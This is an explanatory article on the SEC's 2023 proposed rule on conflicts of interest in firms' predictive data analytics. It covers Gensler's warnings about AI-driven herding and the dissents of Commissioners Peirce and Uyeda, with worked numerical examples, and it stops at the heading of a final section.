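# Hester Peirce and Gary Gensler on AI risk in financial markets

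## The 2023 proposal and the commissioners it divided

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the federal agency that regulates securities markets, brokers and investment advisers. Starting in 2023, its commissioners disagreed openly about artificial intelligence (AI) in finance. Gary Gensler, then the chair, warned that AI could cause a financial crisis and could help firms profit at their customers' expense. Commissioner Hester Peirce thought these fears were overblown and the proposed remedy was hostile to technology. Much of the disagreement was about draft rules that the SEC proposed on July 26, 2023 and withdrew in June 2025.

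The SEC has at most five commissioners. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and by law no more than three may come from one party. In July 2023 all five seats were filled, by Democrats Gensler, Caroline Crenshaw and Jaime Lizárraga and Republicans Peirce and Mark Uyeda. Gensler chaired the agency from April 2021 to January 20, 2025. Peirce worked on the SEC's staff from 2000 to 2008 and was a commissioner from 2018 to October 2, 2026. Uyeda has been a commissioner since June 2022 and was acting chair for three months in early 2025.

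### The law already in force

The proposal concerned two kinds of firm that American law treats differently. An investment adviser gives advice or manages money for a fee and owes clients a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty of care and loyalty. The adviser may not put its own interests ahead of the client's, and it must either remove any conflict of interest or disclose it fully and fairly.

A different rule governs brokers, who carry out customers' trades. Under Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019, a broker who recommends an investment to a retail customer must act in that customer's best interest. The broker must also have written policies for finding conflicts of interest related to its recommendations and for disclosing, reducing or eliminating them.

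Much depends on what counts as a recommendation. A broker who phones a customer and urges the purchase of a particular fund has plainly made one, but an app that tells the same customer a stock has risen 9% that day probably has not. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), the release that accompanied the draft rules, lists research pages, news alerts and watch-list emails among the things that have generally fallen outside the term. Robinhood, a broker whose customers choose their own trades in an app, told the SEC in 2021 that Regulation Best Interest did not apply to its business model. An investor-rights clinic at Pace University reported to the SEC that same year that novice investors often believe they are getting advice from push notifications and lists of the day's top movers.

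The antifraud statutes still apply to a prompt that falls short of a recommendation, as do the rules on communications with the public from FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body. Gensler made a narrower point in the SEC's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics*. A firm must not put its own interests first when it gives advice or a recommendation, and he wanted the same to hold for prompts that are neither.

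### From GameStop to a 3–2 vote

The proposal grew out of the GameStop episode of January 2021, which had little to do with AI. Small investors, many trading on their phones and swapping tips on Reddit, drove the video-game retailer's share price up more than tenfold. Several brokers, including Robinhood, then restricted purchases, and committees in both houses of Congress held hearings. Some of the concern at the hearings was about the trading apps, with their game-like features and advertisements aimed at particular groups of investors.

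On August 27, 2021, the SEC asked for public comment on what it called digital engagement practices, including behavioural prompts, leaderboards, badges, celebrations after a trade, and marketing that varies by customer. It received more than 2,300 comments, many on a short form for individual investors. Lincoln Li, a professional game designer, described starting as a value investor and sliding into day trading after using trading apps for a while. Robinhood and two trade associations generally opposed new rules, and Robinhood argued that investors can handle conflicts of interest if firms disclose them. Comments like Li's are good evidence that some customers felt pushed, but because they came from people who chose to write in, they don't show how common the experience was or what it cost.

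Seven weeks later, on October 14, SEC staff published their report on the GameStop events. It named four areas for the Commission to address, and Gensler presented the 2023 proposal as a response to one of them.

By then the subject had widened from the design of trading apps to almost any predictive software that a firm uses with investors. The release has one worked case of harm from such software, a 2022 settlement with Charles Schwab. Schwab had marketed an automated advice service with no advisory fee and said that its portfolios came from a disciplined method. The SEC alleged that the portfolios held preset amounts of cash because those amounts guaranteed revenue to a Schwab affiliate. The software passed this conflict of interest on to the whole customer base, but the SEC brought the case under existing law, as a failure of disclosure.

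On July 26, 2023, the Commission voted to propose the rules. Powell (2023) reported in *SEC proposes rules on predictive analytics, internet advisers* that Gensler, Crenshaw and Lizárraga voted in favour and Peirce and Uyeda against. The vote opened a public comment period, which ran to October 10, and the Commission would have had to vote again to adopt any rule.

### How the rule would have worked

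The proposal contained two rules with nearly the same text, one for brokers and one for advisers. The SEC based both on its power under the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act to prohibit or restrict conflicts of interest that it deems contrary to the public interest. The rules differed mainly in who counted as an investor. Under the broker rule, investors were individuals who used the firm's services for personal, family or household purposes. Under the adviser rule, they were any clients or prospective clients, plus anyone who had invested or might invest in a fund the adviser runs.

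The mechanics are easiest to follow with an example. Take a brokerage app that charges no commission and earns money each time a customer trades, because trading firms pay it for the orders. A model in the app decides which push notification to send. It scores every candidate message as *S* = *p* + *w* × *r*, where *p* is the chance that the customer taps on the message, *r* is the revenue in dollars that the broker expects from the trades that follow, and *w* is the weight that the broker gives to revenue. Tonight there are two candidates (the numbers are invented):

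| Message | *p* | *r* | Score if *w* = 0 | Score if *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder of a monthly deposit into an index fund | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Alert about options on a fast-moving stock | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

With no weight on revenue the customer gets the reminder. At any weight above about 0.13 the customer gets the options alert.

The broker would first ask whether the model was a covered technology. The definition included any analytical, technological or computational function, and any algorithm, model or similar method, that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". The notification model predicts taps and trades and is designed to prompt them, so it would easily have qualified. A web page that only showed a customer's balance and past returns would not have qualified, nor would a chatbot for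 resetting passwords.

**Investor interaction.** The proposed rule would have applied only where a firm used the technology in engaging or communicating with an investor. A notification would have counted even if it did not amount to a recommendation, which took the proposal beyond Regulation Best Interest. The rule would also have covered a human broker who emails a customer an idea generated by a model, and an adviser who trades a client's account without speaking to the client. It would have excluded back-office work, such as routing orders and settling trades, and contacts made solely to meet a legal obligation or give clerical help. A chatbot that resets passwords and also discusses what to buy would have been covered, because its help is not solely clerical.

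A **conflict of interest** existed whenever the technology took into consideration an interest of the firm or of a person associated with it. The text set no minimum weight for that interest. Our broker has a conflict because *r* appears in the formula, and it would still have one at *w* = 0.01, a weight too small to change which message it sends.

**Evaluation and testing.** The broker would have had to examine the model for conflicts in both its intended and its foreseeable uses. It would have had to test the model before launch, before any material change, and periodically after that. The SEC left the method to the broker, whose staff might read the source code and check how the model weights its data. They might also run an A/B test, sending notifications with *w* = 0 to one group of customers and *w* = 0.5 to another, and compare how the two groups trade. A broker that had licensed the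 model from a vendor and could not see inside it would still have had to comply. The SEC acknowledged in the release that firms using "black box" models might be unable to identify all their conflicts, in which case they would have had to modify the models, restrict their use or stop using them with investors.

**Determination.** A broker that found a conflict would have had to decide whether it put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's. At *w* = 0.01 the customer still receives the reminder, so the broker could reasonably conclude that its own interest had changed nothing, write down why, and leave the model unchanged. At *w* = 0.5 the customer receives an options alert because options pay the broker better, which is much harder to defend.

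The proposal would have required a firm to eliminate any conflict that put its own interests first, or neutralize the conflict's effect, promptly after it determined or reasonably should have determined that the conflict existed. To eliminate the conflict in our example, the broker could set *w* to zero. To neutralize it, the broker might keep the revenue term but use it only to break ties between messages that serve the customer equally well. Disclosing in the terms of service that revenue influences notifications would not have been enough. This was the sharpest break with existing law. The SEC reasoned that disclosure about such complex and changeable software would be too long and technical for investors to follow. The only exception was for conflicts that exist solely because a firm wants to open a new account.

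Even setting *w* = 0 might not have removed the conflict. The model would then optimize for taps, and as the SEC had observed in its 2021 request, a platform may gain from how often people visit and how long they stay. If taps lead to trades and trades bring in money, *p* also partly measures the broker's interest. The definition of a conflict covers anything that takes that interest "into consideration", and its limits are not obvious.

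The broker would have needed written policies for evaluating its technologies, deciding whether a conflict puts the firm first, and choosing a remedy. Before launch, it would have had to describe in writing the model's material features and any conflicts they created. It would also have had to review these policies and descriptions at least once a year and document each review. Its records would have included a list of every covered technology it used with investors, the date and method of each test, the reasoning behind each determination, and every time someone altered, overrode or disabled a technology. It would have had to keep these records for six years.

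The same steps apply to a spreadsheet that the SEC itself gave as an example, which uses past correlations between the business cycle and the returns of different asset classes to suggest a mix of investments. It would have been a covered technology because its purpose is to guide what the investor does. Showing a client the result, or just mentioning it in a meeting, would have been an investor interaction. If the spreadsheet contained only market returns, it would have taken no interest of the firm into account, and there would have been no conflict to eliminate. But the adviser would have known this only after evaluating and testing the spreadsheet. It would still have had to describe the spreadsheet in writing, enter it on the list, retest it from time to time and cover it in the annual review. Read literally, the duty to record alterations would have applied to a change to a formula.

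The SEC did say that firms could take simpler steps for simple tools, such as checking whether a spreadsheet gives weight to the firm's own revenue. That check is quick for most workbooks, but a large adviser may have hundreds of them. Simple tools can also go wrong in the way the SEC feared. Suppose fees fall on both the adviser's own funds and identical funds from competitors, but an assistant updates only the adviser's fees in the workbook. The workbook will now favour the adviser's funds. By the logic of a similar example in the release, this is a conflict, even though nobody intended it. If the assistant had updated only the competitors' fees, the client might have lost just as much, but there would have been no conflict under the proposed rule.

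### Withdrawal and departures

The Commission never held a second vote. Gensler left on January 20, 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, and Paul Atkins became chair that April. On June 12, 2025, the SEC announced that it was withdrawing the proposal and 13 others, including a rule on outsourcing by advisers and one on how brokers execute orders. The withdrawal took effect on June 17. In the notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the Commission wrote only that it did not intend to issue final rules on these proposals, without assessing their merits, and that any future action would begin with a new proposal. Swan and Appelman (2025) pointed out in *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals* that this would also require a new round of public comment.

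Peirce outlasted the proposal by more than a year. Volkova (2026), in *SEC Commissioner Peirce to leave agency*, reported on September 25 that she would leave on October 2. Crenshaw and Lizárraga had already left, so her exit left only Atkins and Uyeda on the Commission.

Three seats are still empty. On November 12 Trump nominated Kristin Johnson, a former member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and Steven Levine, a former general counsel of the White House Council of Economic Advisers. Johnson would take Crenshaw's old seat, which Law360's *Former CFTC Commissioner Among Trump's Picks For SEC* described as Democratic, and Levine would take Peirce's. The Senate Banking Committee backed both nominees 24 to 0 on December 1, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Banking Committee Advances Johnson, Levine to Full Senate Vote* (2026), but the full Senate still has to vote before the new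 Congress meets in January. Uyeda, who voted against the proposal, is the only commissioner from July 2023 still in office.

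## Gensler's warnings about herding, concentration and conflicts of interest

Gensler worried about AI in finance before he ran the SEC. As a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he wrote a paper on the subject with Lily Bailey, then his research assistant. As SEC chair, he made two independent arguments, which he called "macro" and "micro". The macro argument was that AI could make the whole financial system more fragile. The micro argument was about what a firm's software might do to an individual investor.

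### The 2020 paper

Deep learning is the branch of AI that finds patterns in data with many-layered neural networks. In *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*, Gensler and Bailey (2020) expected deep learning to make finance more efficient, open it to more people and help firms manage risk. They also argued that once most of the industry had adopted the technology, financial firms might become more alike and more interconnected, and gaps might open in regulation. In *This 2020 paper details SEC chair’s concerns about AI and finance*, Vereckey summarised the five ways they thought this could happen.

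One way herding can arise is through shared data. In many fields people have come to rely on a few datasets, as they have on Google's for road traffic. Models trained on the same data tend to make the same predictions, and their users crowd into the same trades. This can happen even if every firm builds its own model.

Another source of risk is the design of the models. Before 2008, much of the financial sector relied on three credit-rating agencies to assess collateralized debt obligations, which are securities backed by pools of loans, so many firms repeated the agencies' mistakes. Gensler and Bailey saw a similar danger in widely used models. They added that deep learning models can be unusually sensitive, which could make rare, extreme events more prominent.

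The regulatory pathway comes from uneven adoption of deep learning. Lightly regulated start-ups will probably adopt it faster than big banks, which face more rules, or small community institutions, which have less money. Some financial activity may then move to the firms that regulators watch least.

Algorithms at different firms might also coordinate. If they communicate while each is optimizing its own results, they may settle on the same strategy. Regulators who cannot explain a model's outputs might discover this only after it has caused damage.

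The last pathway is the user interface. If many firms offer investment advice through similar chatbots, their customers could rush into or out of an asset class together.

### From a few base models to a crisis

On July 17, 2023, nine days before the SEC voted on its proposal, Gensler gave a speech that the agency published as *“Isaac Newton to AI” Remarks before the National Press Club*. He said that recent advances in generative AI had made the dangers in the 2020 paper more likely. His argument has five steps:

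1. AI needs enormous amounts of data and computing power, which favours large developers. When other companies build applications on a base model (a large general model, also called a foundation model), their use of it supplies more data and improves it further. The market may end up with one base model or a handful.
2. Many financial firms build their own applications on those few models, or buy data from the same few aggregators.
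3. These firms therefore receive the same signal about what to buy or sell.
4. They act on it in similar ways. Gensler called this herding, and he called a system with so little variety a monoculture.
5. Financial firms are closely interconnected, so a shared mistake spreads to others.

He returned to the argument at Yale Law School on February 13, 2024, in a speech published as *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law*. In the film *Her*, a man falls in love with an AI assistant and learns that it is also talking to 8,316 other people. Gensler borrowed that number and asked the audience to imagine 8,316 financial institutions relying on one base model or data source. He also said that thousands of real firms were looking to build on a handful of models.

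At Yale, Gensler defended his prediction of concentration by analogy. He said the US had one leading search engine, one leading retail platform and three leading cloud providers, each with ties to a leading AI model: Microsoft through OpenAI, Amazon through Anthropic and Google through its own Gemini. This is a reasonable argument about where the industry might go.

Gensler said less about why the same signal would lead to the same trade. Two firms can use the same model for different purposes, with different clients and different limits on what they may hold. According to Reg Compliance Watch's *‘Deep learning’ foreshadows risks, says Gensler*, he cited subprime mortgages before 2008, certain stocks in the dot-com bubble, and the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s as precedents for herding. Those episodes are good evidence that herding can be ruinous, but they happened without modern AI,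 so they don't show whether AI would make herding more common.

### What a shared model changes

To illustrate the danger with invented numbers, suppose each of the 8,316 firms uses a model to decide whether to sell an asset, and each model has a 5% chance of wrongly recommending a sale. Suppose also that every firm follows the recommendation.

If the errors are independent, about 416 firms will sell by mistake, give or take 20. More than 500 mistaken sellers would be very unlikely, since that is over four standard deviations above the average. If all the firms use one model, the average is still 416, but there is a 5% chance that every firm sells by mistake and a 95% chance that none do.

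Gensler expected two or three models, which falls between these extremes. One case in the table has three models, each serving a third of the firms and making errors independently.

| Models in use | Average number of mistaken sellers | Chance that more than 2,000 sell | Chance that all 8,316 sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per firm | 416 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Three, shared equally | 416 | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
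| One for all | 416 | 5% | 5% |

Going from one model to three cuts the chance of a total rout to one in 8,000. It also makes a partial rout almost three times as likely, because any of the three models can fail and each failure affects at least 2,772 firms. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many sellers the market can absorb.

The effect doesn't need perfect agreement, so it can occur even though real firms would not obey a model blindly. For *n* firms with error rate *p*, where the errors of any two firms have correlation *ρ*, the standard deviation of the number of mistaken sellers is √(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)). This is the 20 above when *ρ* = 0 and about 570 when *ρ* = 0.1, a weak correlation.

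Adding more firms doesn't help much either, because it tends to cancel out independent errors but not a shared one. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee reached a similar result for AI agents built on the same foundation model. They showed mathematically that the expected loss in the worst cases cannot fall below a certain level, however many agents there are. Their result supports Gensler's logic, but it assumes a shared model and so doesn't establish how much real firms have in common.

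### Why he thought checks on single firms would fail

Regulators already expect financial firms to test and monitor the models they use. Gensler told the Press Club that the guidance on doing so, mostly written before the new wave of AI, needed updating and would not be enough even then.

In the illustration, an examiner who visited any one of the 8,316 firms would find a model that is wrong 5% of the time, whichever row of the table describes the market, so every firm could pass. Someone would have to ask all the firms which model they use and compare the answers to find the danger. Checks on the soundness of single firms are microprudential, and Gensler wanted macroprudential measures, which aim at the stability of the whole system.

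Gensler also saw a problem of jurisdiction. In his *Remarks before the Financial Stability Oversight Council* in December 2023, he told the heads of the main US financial regulators that their agencies generally regulate particular entities or activities. A base model used across the industry does not fall neatly under any one agency, and its developer may be a technology company that no financial regulator supervises. He called this a "horizontal" issue in an interview with the Financial Times, and according to The Hill's *AI-caused financial crisis ‘nearly unavoidable’ without regulation* (2023), he acknowledged that the SEC's own proposal did not solve it.

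Gensler was much vaguer about remedies than about the risks. He called for updated guidance on model risk and "new thinking" on macroprudential policy, and he asked regulators to consider how firms across the system depend on a given model or data aggregator. He didn't say in these speeches whether firms should have to report which models they use, whether to limit how many firms may share one, or who should supervise the developers. Gensler and Bailey had discussed policy tools at the end of their paper, but as chair he spoke of the need for intervention without choosing a tool. The macro argument is therefore difficult to judge as policy, because nobody can weigh the costs and benefits of an unspecified measure.

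### His forecasts of a crisis

Gensler was bolder in interviews than in his prepared speeches, where he said that AI "may play a central role in the after-action reports" of a future crisis. In a New York Times interview in the summer of 2023, he dropped the "may" and said he expected the US to end up with two or three foundation models (Morris and Daniel, 2023, *SEC Chair Gary Gensler predicts A.I. ‘will be the center of future crises’*). Vereckey noted that he also told Bloomberg that AI could cause "the crisis of 2032 or 2028".

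His most famous forecast comes from the Financial Times interview in October 2023. News reports quoted him as saying that an AI-caused crisis was "nearly unavoidable" within a decade unless regulators acted. But in the interview, which Today in the Markets reposted as *Gary Gensler urges regulators to tame AI risks to financial stability*, only the words "nearly unavoidable" of this forecast are his. The ten-year limit and the condition about regulators are the newspaper's paraphrase. Later in the article, the same two words come right after his remark about the "economics of networks", the forces that he thought would concentrate the market in a few models. He may have been at least as sure of the concentration as of the crisis.

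Gensler said he expected a future crisis in which people would discover that they had all relied on one model or one data aggregator, perhaps in the mortgage market or in some sector of the stock market. According to the article, he expected it in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Network economics might explain why there would be few models, but not when they would fail, and he gave no other basis for the dates. It is too early to call the forecasts wrong, because 2028 is still more than a year away.

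### Conflicts of interest at scale

Gensler's micro argument begins with what he called narrowcasting, in which a firm with enough data can choose a different message, product or price for each customer. He told the Press Club that this helps sellers find the most each person is willing to pay, which moves value from customers to producers.

In finance, Gensler was most concerned about the optimization function, the formula whose value the software is designed to maximize. That formula may include the firm's revenue as well as the investor's interest, as in the notification model described earlier. In his statement on the day of the vote, Gensler said that an app has a conflict if it optimizes for its owner's interests "and not solely for yours".

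Gensler illustrated conflicts of interest with a story about his childhood. His mother so often dressed him in green and his identical twin, Rob, in red that he might now respond less well to green prompts. A trading app could learn this from his behaviour, just as streaming services had learned that he likes romantic comedies. He asked whether an app that then stopped showing him green would be doing so to benefit his investment decisions or the firm's revenue.

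The colour of a button is not an investment recommendation, but it might still affect whether he trades. This is why Gensler wanted protection to cover prompts that fall short of advice.

He thought scale made this worse, because software can repeat a conflict across a firm's entire customer base. To use invented numbers again, if a better-chosen colour led one customer in a hundred to make a trade they would otherwise have skipped, a broker who used it on 200 clients would cause two extra trades, while an app with ten million users would cause 100,000 with a single notification. Each customer might lose only a few dollars, too little to notice or complain about.

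This argument depends on firms tuning their prompts for revenue in ways that hurt customers, not on a financial crisis or a shared model. Gensler mostly described such tuning as something that could happen. In the statement and the speeches, he named no broker that had done it with colours or anything similar.

The micro-level risks in his speeches also included fraud, biased decisions, and AI models that generate false information. At Yale, he asked whether a broker's model could produce a false reason to recommend an unsuitable investment, just as a model can produce a fictitious court case for a lawyer's brief. But he thought existing law already dealt with much of this, because brokers and advisers remain responsible for recommendations that come from a model and, in his words, "fraud is fraud" whatever tool the fraudster uses.

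### What he granted in AI's favour

Gensler called AI the most transformative technology of our time, on a par with the internet and the mass production of cars. He said it could make finance more efficient, bring in people the industry had left out, and improve customers' experience. Firms were already using it to run call centres, open accounts, check compliance and trade. He described the SEC as "technology neutral" and told the Press Club that the agency's staff could benefit from using more AI in market surveillance, examinations and enforcement.

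### The 2026 warning about an AI bubble

Since leaving the SEC, Gensler has given a different warning, telling CNN on November 16, 2026, that AI was "already a bubble". *Former SEC Chairman Gary Gensler Says AI Is "Already a Bubble"* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes his reasoning that capital markets pay for a new technology's infrastructure before the revenue arrives, as they did with electricity in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s, and that at some point the investment levels off and shrinks. He expected a recession, mild or severe, to begin before the 2028 presidential election.

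Gensler cited estimates that companies are spending $800 billion a year on AI infrastructure, according to The Express Tribune's *Former Wall Street regulator warns AI bubble could burst, trigger recession* (2026). The Chinese news service Cailian Press reported more of his argument in *前SEC主席重磅研判* (2026). He said that big technology companies were spending five times as much as three years earlier and that lenders had lent too much, too quickly. He also said that circular financing, in which companies fund their own customers, and off-balance-sheet deals were hiding how much the lenders stood to lose. He thought the largest companies might survive, but heavily indebted firms renting out computing power could go bankrupt. He expected a slump like the one after the dot-com boom and milder than that of 2008.

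The market strategist Ed Yardeni, quoted in the same report, did not agree that a crash was coming. He pointed out that chipmakers' shares were cheaper relative to earnings than the market as a whole, and he thought worry about high prices was helping to keep them in check.

Gensler's timing has also varied a little. On November 20, 2026, *Agents of Tech*, in the newsletter Power and Consequences that he runs with the economist Simon Johnson, gave his forecast as "some breakage" in the next 18 to 30 months. That window runs from May 2028 to May 2029, past the election. Ten days later, in *Episode 40* of their podcast, he and Johnson said a storm was "likely coming" and asked how the debt and opacity behind AI investment might affect it.

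Gensler's recent warning about a bubble is separate from his 2023 forecast about herding, although 2028 appears in both. The forecast was about trades that firms make on the advice of AI, while the recent warning is about the money that companies borrow and spend to build it. Data centres could go bankrupt even if no bank or broker had ever used a model to trade. A recession in 2028 that began with unpaid loans on data centres would confirm his warning about a bubble but would not test the one about herding.

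## Peirce's and Uyeda's objections

Peirce and Uyeda explained their votes against the 2023 proposal in separate statements on July 26, 2023. Both thought the rule was far too broad, and Peirce also attacked the thinking behind it. In her dissent, *Through the Looking Glass*, she called the proposal a mirror that showed how distorted the Commission's view of technology and investors had become.

### Was the rule neutral about technology?

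The SEC described the rule as technology neutral because it didn't tell firms which tools to use. Peirce replied that a rule cannot be neutral if it imposes a uniquely onerous review on one class of tools, and she accused the majority of "banning technologies we do not like".

The two sides meant different things by "neutral." The rule would have applied the same text to a neural network and a spreadsheet, but Peirce was right that it would not have treated software and people alike. Suppose two brokers recommend the same options trade because it pays them well. One thought of it himself, and the other got it from a model that weighs the firm's revenue. Regulation Best Interest covers both recommendations, but only the second broker's firm would have had to test and document the model and eliminate or neutralize the conflict.

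She also asked why AI's complexity should call for special rules when humans are even more complex. The SEC based its case partly on scale, since software can spread a conflict across a firm's whole customer base. The SEC also pointed out that firms can use an A/B test to measure how a conflict affects customers. That is much harder with a human broker, because a firm can't repeat the same interaction with and without the commission.

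"Banning" overstates what the rule would have done, since it did not prohibit any specific technology. But the SEC conceded in the release that compliance costs might lead firms to give up some tools, even tools with no conflict of interest. It added that slower development could be a benefit if it kept flawed products off the market. The SEC did not quantify either effect.

### Disclosure and the capable investor

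Peirce was most troubled by what the SEC wrote about disclosure. American securities regulation relies heavily on firms disclosing the facts so that investors can decide for themselves. She said the SEC now saw investors as "powerless pawns", and asked whether it would next make their investment decisions for them.

She also thought the SEC had hinted that some people are especially vulnerable because of their sex, age, height or parents' education. The footnote she cited is weak support for this, because it refers to a study that found these traits predict attitudes to risk, which are different from being easy to manipulate.

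The SEC's argument was partly about the timing of disclosure. Suppose the brokerage app described earlier sends three notifications every trading day. When a customer opens an account, the broker can disclose that revenue influences the messages, but not whether it influenced a particular one. If the broker included a disclosure with each message, the customer would receive about 750 notices a year, and the broker might have to revise them whenever the model changed.

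The other part was that disclosure gives people information, but a prompt may work through habit or excitement. A customer can know that the broker profits from options trades and still tap on the alert. The SEC also worried that people might overreact to disclosure, and cited a 2004 Federal Trade Commission experiment in which information about mortgage brokers' pay led customers towards more expensive loans.

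Peirce asked where this reasoning would stop. If people cannot resist prompts tailored to them, regulators could justify intervening in many other areas. The proposal would have restricted only prompts that put the firm's interest first, and customers would still have been free to buy whatever they liked. But it would not have let customers knowingly accept an app that favours messages that are profitable for the firm in exchange for commission-free trading.

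Gensler answered the criticism in December 2023 at a meeting of the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee. According to Nelson, he said that even under existing rules, brokers and advisers cannot deal with these conflicts "through disclosure alone". They must still act in the investor's best interest after disclosing a conflict.

Gensler's point is correct for advice and recommendations. The SEC explained in a footnote to the release that disclosure and consent do not by themselves satisfy an adviser's duty to act in the client's best interest, although they can keep the conflict itself from being a breach. But the point does not extend to brokers' other prompts, where the proposal would have changed the law most. Gensler's answer also made the rule look less necessary, because the proposal added less if existing law already required much of the same.

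The SEC had considered requiring a standard disclosure form instead, on which firms would have listed their technologies, the data and outside vendors behind them, and any conflicts. It doubted that this would be enough for informed consent, but noted that the form might let investors see which firms used the same underlying technology. Regulators would need similar information to assess Gensler's separate worry about herding.

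### Whether existing duties were enough

Peirce argued that advisers' fiduciary duty, Regulation Best Interest and FINRA's rules already required firms to deal with conflicts of interest in their software. "We already have the ability to pursue bad actors", she said. The Schwab settlement supports her argument, since the SEC acted against an automated adviser with a conflict of interest without needing a new rule.

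In a statement the SEC published on the day of the vote, Gensler replied that existing rules left a gap for prompts that are neither advice nor recommendations. That gap is a good reason to regulate brokers' apps, but a weaker reason to add a second set of procedures for recommendations that Regulation Best Interest already covers.

Peirce knew that the proposal went beyond Regulation Best Interest, the 2019 rule on brokers' recommendations. She asked whether the SEC had the authority to regulate brokers' other interactions with investors, or was indirectly expanding that rule. The Dodd-Frank Act provision that the SEC quoted as its authority does not mention recommendations, which favours the SEC's position, but no court ever considered the question.

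The Investor Advisory Committee's draft recommendation took a position between the two sides. The committee thought the proposal's definitions were too broad and noted that the proposal covered all conflicts, even immaterial ones. It wanted a narrower rule for technologies that interact directly with investors, and it preferred Regulation Best Interest's mix of disclosure, mitigation and elimination. It also wanted the SEC to treat certain conduct, such as the use of digital features that encourage trading, as a recommendation. Extending an existing rule in this way would have closed much of the gap that worried Gensler.

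Lizárraga objected that the committee had paid too much attention to firms and had little basis for saying the proposal might hurt investors. Peirce asked the committee whether the SEC should pause the rule to consult investors, whether guidance would be enough, and what a suitably narrowed rule would look like.

Crenshaw had voted for the proposal, but in remarks that the SEC published on March 27, 2025, she recalled asking in July 2023 whether its scope was appropriate. She had since read the whole comment file and reported that many in the industry thought the scope was not appropriate. She didn't say whether she agreed.

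### Could firms have complied?

Peirce called the required policies "eye-wateringly detailed" and doubted that any firm would know what examiners expected of it. She also found the SEC's estimates of the work hard to believe. The release gives these figures per firm for finding conflicts and dealing with them:

| | Simple technology | Complex technology |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the technology and identify conflicts | 10 hours | 100 hours |
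| Determine which conflicts need action | 5 hours | 50 hours |
| Eliminate or neutralize them | 10 hours | 200 hours |
| **Initial total** | **25 hours ($11,150)** | **350 hours ($156,100)** |
| Each year after that | 12.5 hours ($5,575) | 175 hours ($78,050) |

Peirce quoted the totals correctly, except that she called the 350 hours annual when they are the initial burden.

Her scepticism is easier to justify for complex technology. If a simple firm had 40 spreadsheets, ten hours would allow 15 minutes for each, which might be enough to check whether a spreadsheet gives weight to the firm's revenue. For a firm that uses machine learning, the SEC allowed 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of one person's time, to evaluate everything. But it wrote in the same release that opaque models might require a purpose-built testing system or an outside specialist, and that the costs could be significant.

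The hours also leave out most of the paperwork. The SEC separately estimated that each firm would spend $14,610 a year on policies and procedures, $18,955 on written descriptions of its technology, $2,230 on the annual review and $7,622 on records. The total is $43,417, nearly eight times the $5,575 a year that a simple firm would have spent on the conflicts themselves.

The SEC assumed that 16,182 firms were simple and 1,798 were complex. On that basis, the work in the table would have cost the industry about $461 million initially and $231 million a year afterwards. If half the firms had been complex, the initial cost would have been about $1.5 billion.

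Small firms would have faced the highest costs relative to their size. An adviser with 200 clients that used complex technology would have faced an initial cost of about $780 per client, compared with 78 cents per client for one with 200,000 clients. The SEC wrote that such costs "could" make it harder for small firms to compete, and Peirce asked why it hadn't written "would". In the release, the SEC said competition among software vendors might bring the cost down, but it also expected small firms to have less bargaining power with those vendors.

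Peirce's best technical question was how much testing a firm would need to be confident of finding a single input that favours the firm in a model with thousands of inputs. Testing each input separately is unreliable because, with 2,000 harmless inputs and the usual 5% false-positive rate, about 100 would look suspicious by chance.

The SEC described a better method, which is to compare outcomes for customers and the firm under the model with those under alternative versions. This can reveal a harmful conflict without identifying which input caused it. But the proposed rule defined a conflict by whether the model factored in any interest of the firm. A firm could run the comparison, find no harm to customers and still miss a conflict it was obliged to identify.

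The SEC also considered exempting models trained on large datasets, such as a chatbot trained on much of the internet, if the firm had no reason to think the data favoured its interests. It worried that firms would then avoid testing the data in case they found that it did. Peirce's talk of a ban was nearly accurate for chatbots that firms could neither explain nor adapt, because firms would have had to stop using them with investors.

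### Uyeda's narrower dissent

Uyeda's *Statement on the Proposals re: Conflicts of Interest* is milder than Peirce's about the motives behind the rule. He said that AI could make investment advice cheaper but also had a "potential dark side", including possible harm to market integrity. Peirce acknowledged no such danger in her dissent. Uyeda objected that the Commission had chosen to address conflicts of interest, which it had covered thoroughly in 2019, instead of these risks.

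He also mocked the definition of covered technology, saying that it might extend to a desktop calculator or even an abacus. The calculator example is weak, because the SEC said it meant to exclude tools that only inform and do not guide or predict. His example of an application that shows how a client's retirement savings might grow under different mixes of stocks and bonds is much stronger. Such an application does forecast investment outcomes, so the firm would have had to evaluate and document it even if the firm had no stake in the results.

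Uyeda said that if the problem was broker interactions outside Regulation Best Interest, the SEC should have narrowed the proposal to address that "perceived gap". The SEC had considered this option in the release, but objected that the new testing requirements would then not apply to recommendations, and that brokers would face more prescriptive rules for a mere prompt than for a recommendation. The second result would indeed be odd, but it is also a reason to make the rules for prompts lighter. The committee's idea of treating some prompts as recommendations would have done that.

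Uyeda's last objection was about procedure. Under American administrative law, a final rule may differ from the proposal if it is a "logical outgrowth" of it, which roughly means the public could have seen the change coming. Uyeda said the Commission had a pattern of proposing outlandish provisions, which absorbed commenters' attention, and then adopting something whose details the public had never fully seen. He didn't think a vague question in the proposal gave fair notice. The 2023 release contained more than 100 numbered questions, so the Commission could have claimed that it had raised almost any change.

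At the SEC's roundtable on AI on March 27, 2025, Uyeda, then acting chair, called for a technology-neutral approach based on data and evidence (quoted in Lynn, 2025, *AI in the Financial Industry*). He warned against prescriptive rules that soon go out of date, but also said the Commission had a responsibility to fill any regulatory gaps that AI creates or to provide guidance.

### Peirce on AI after the proposal

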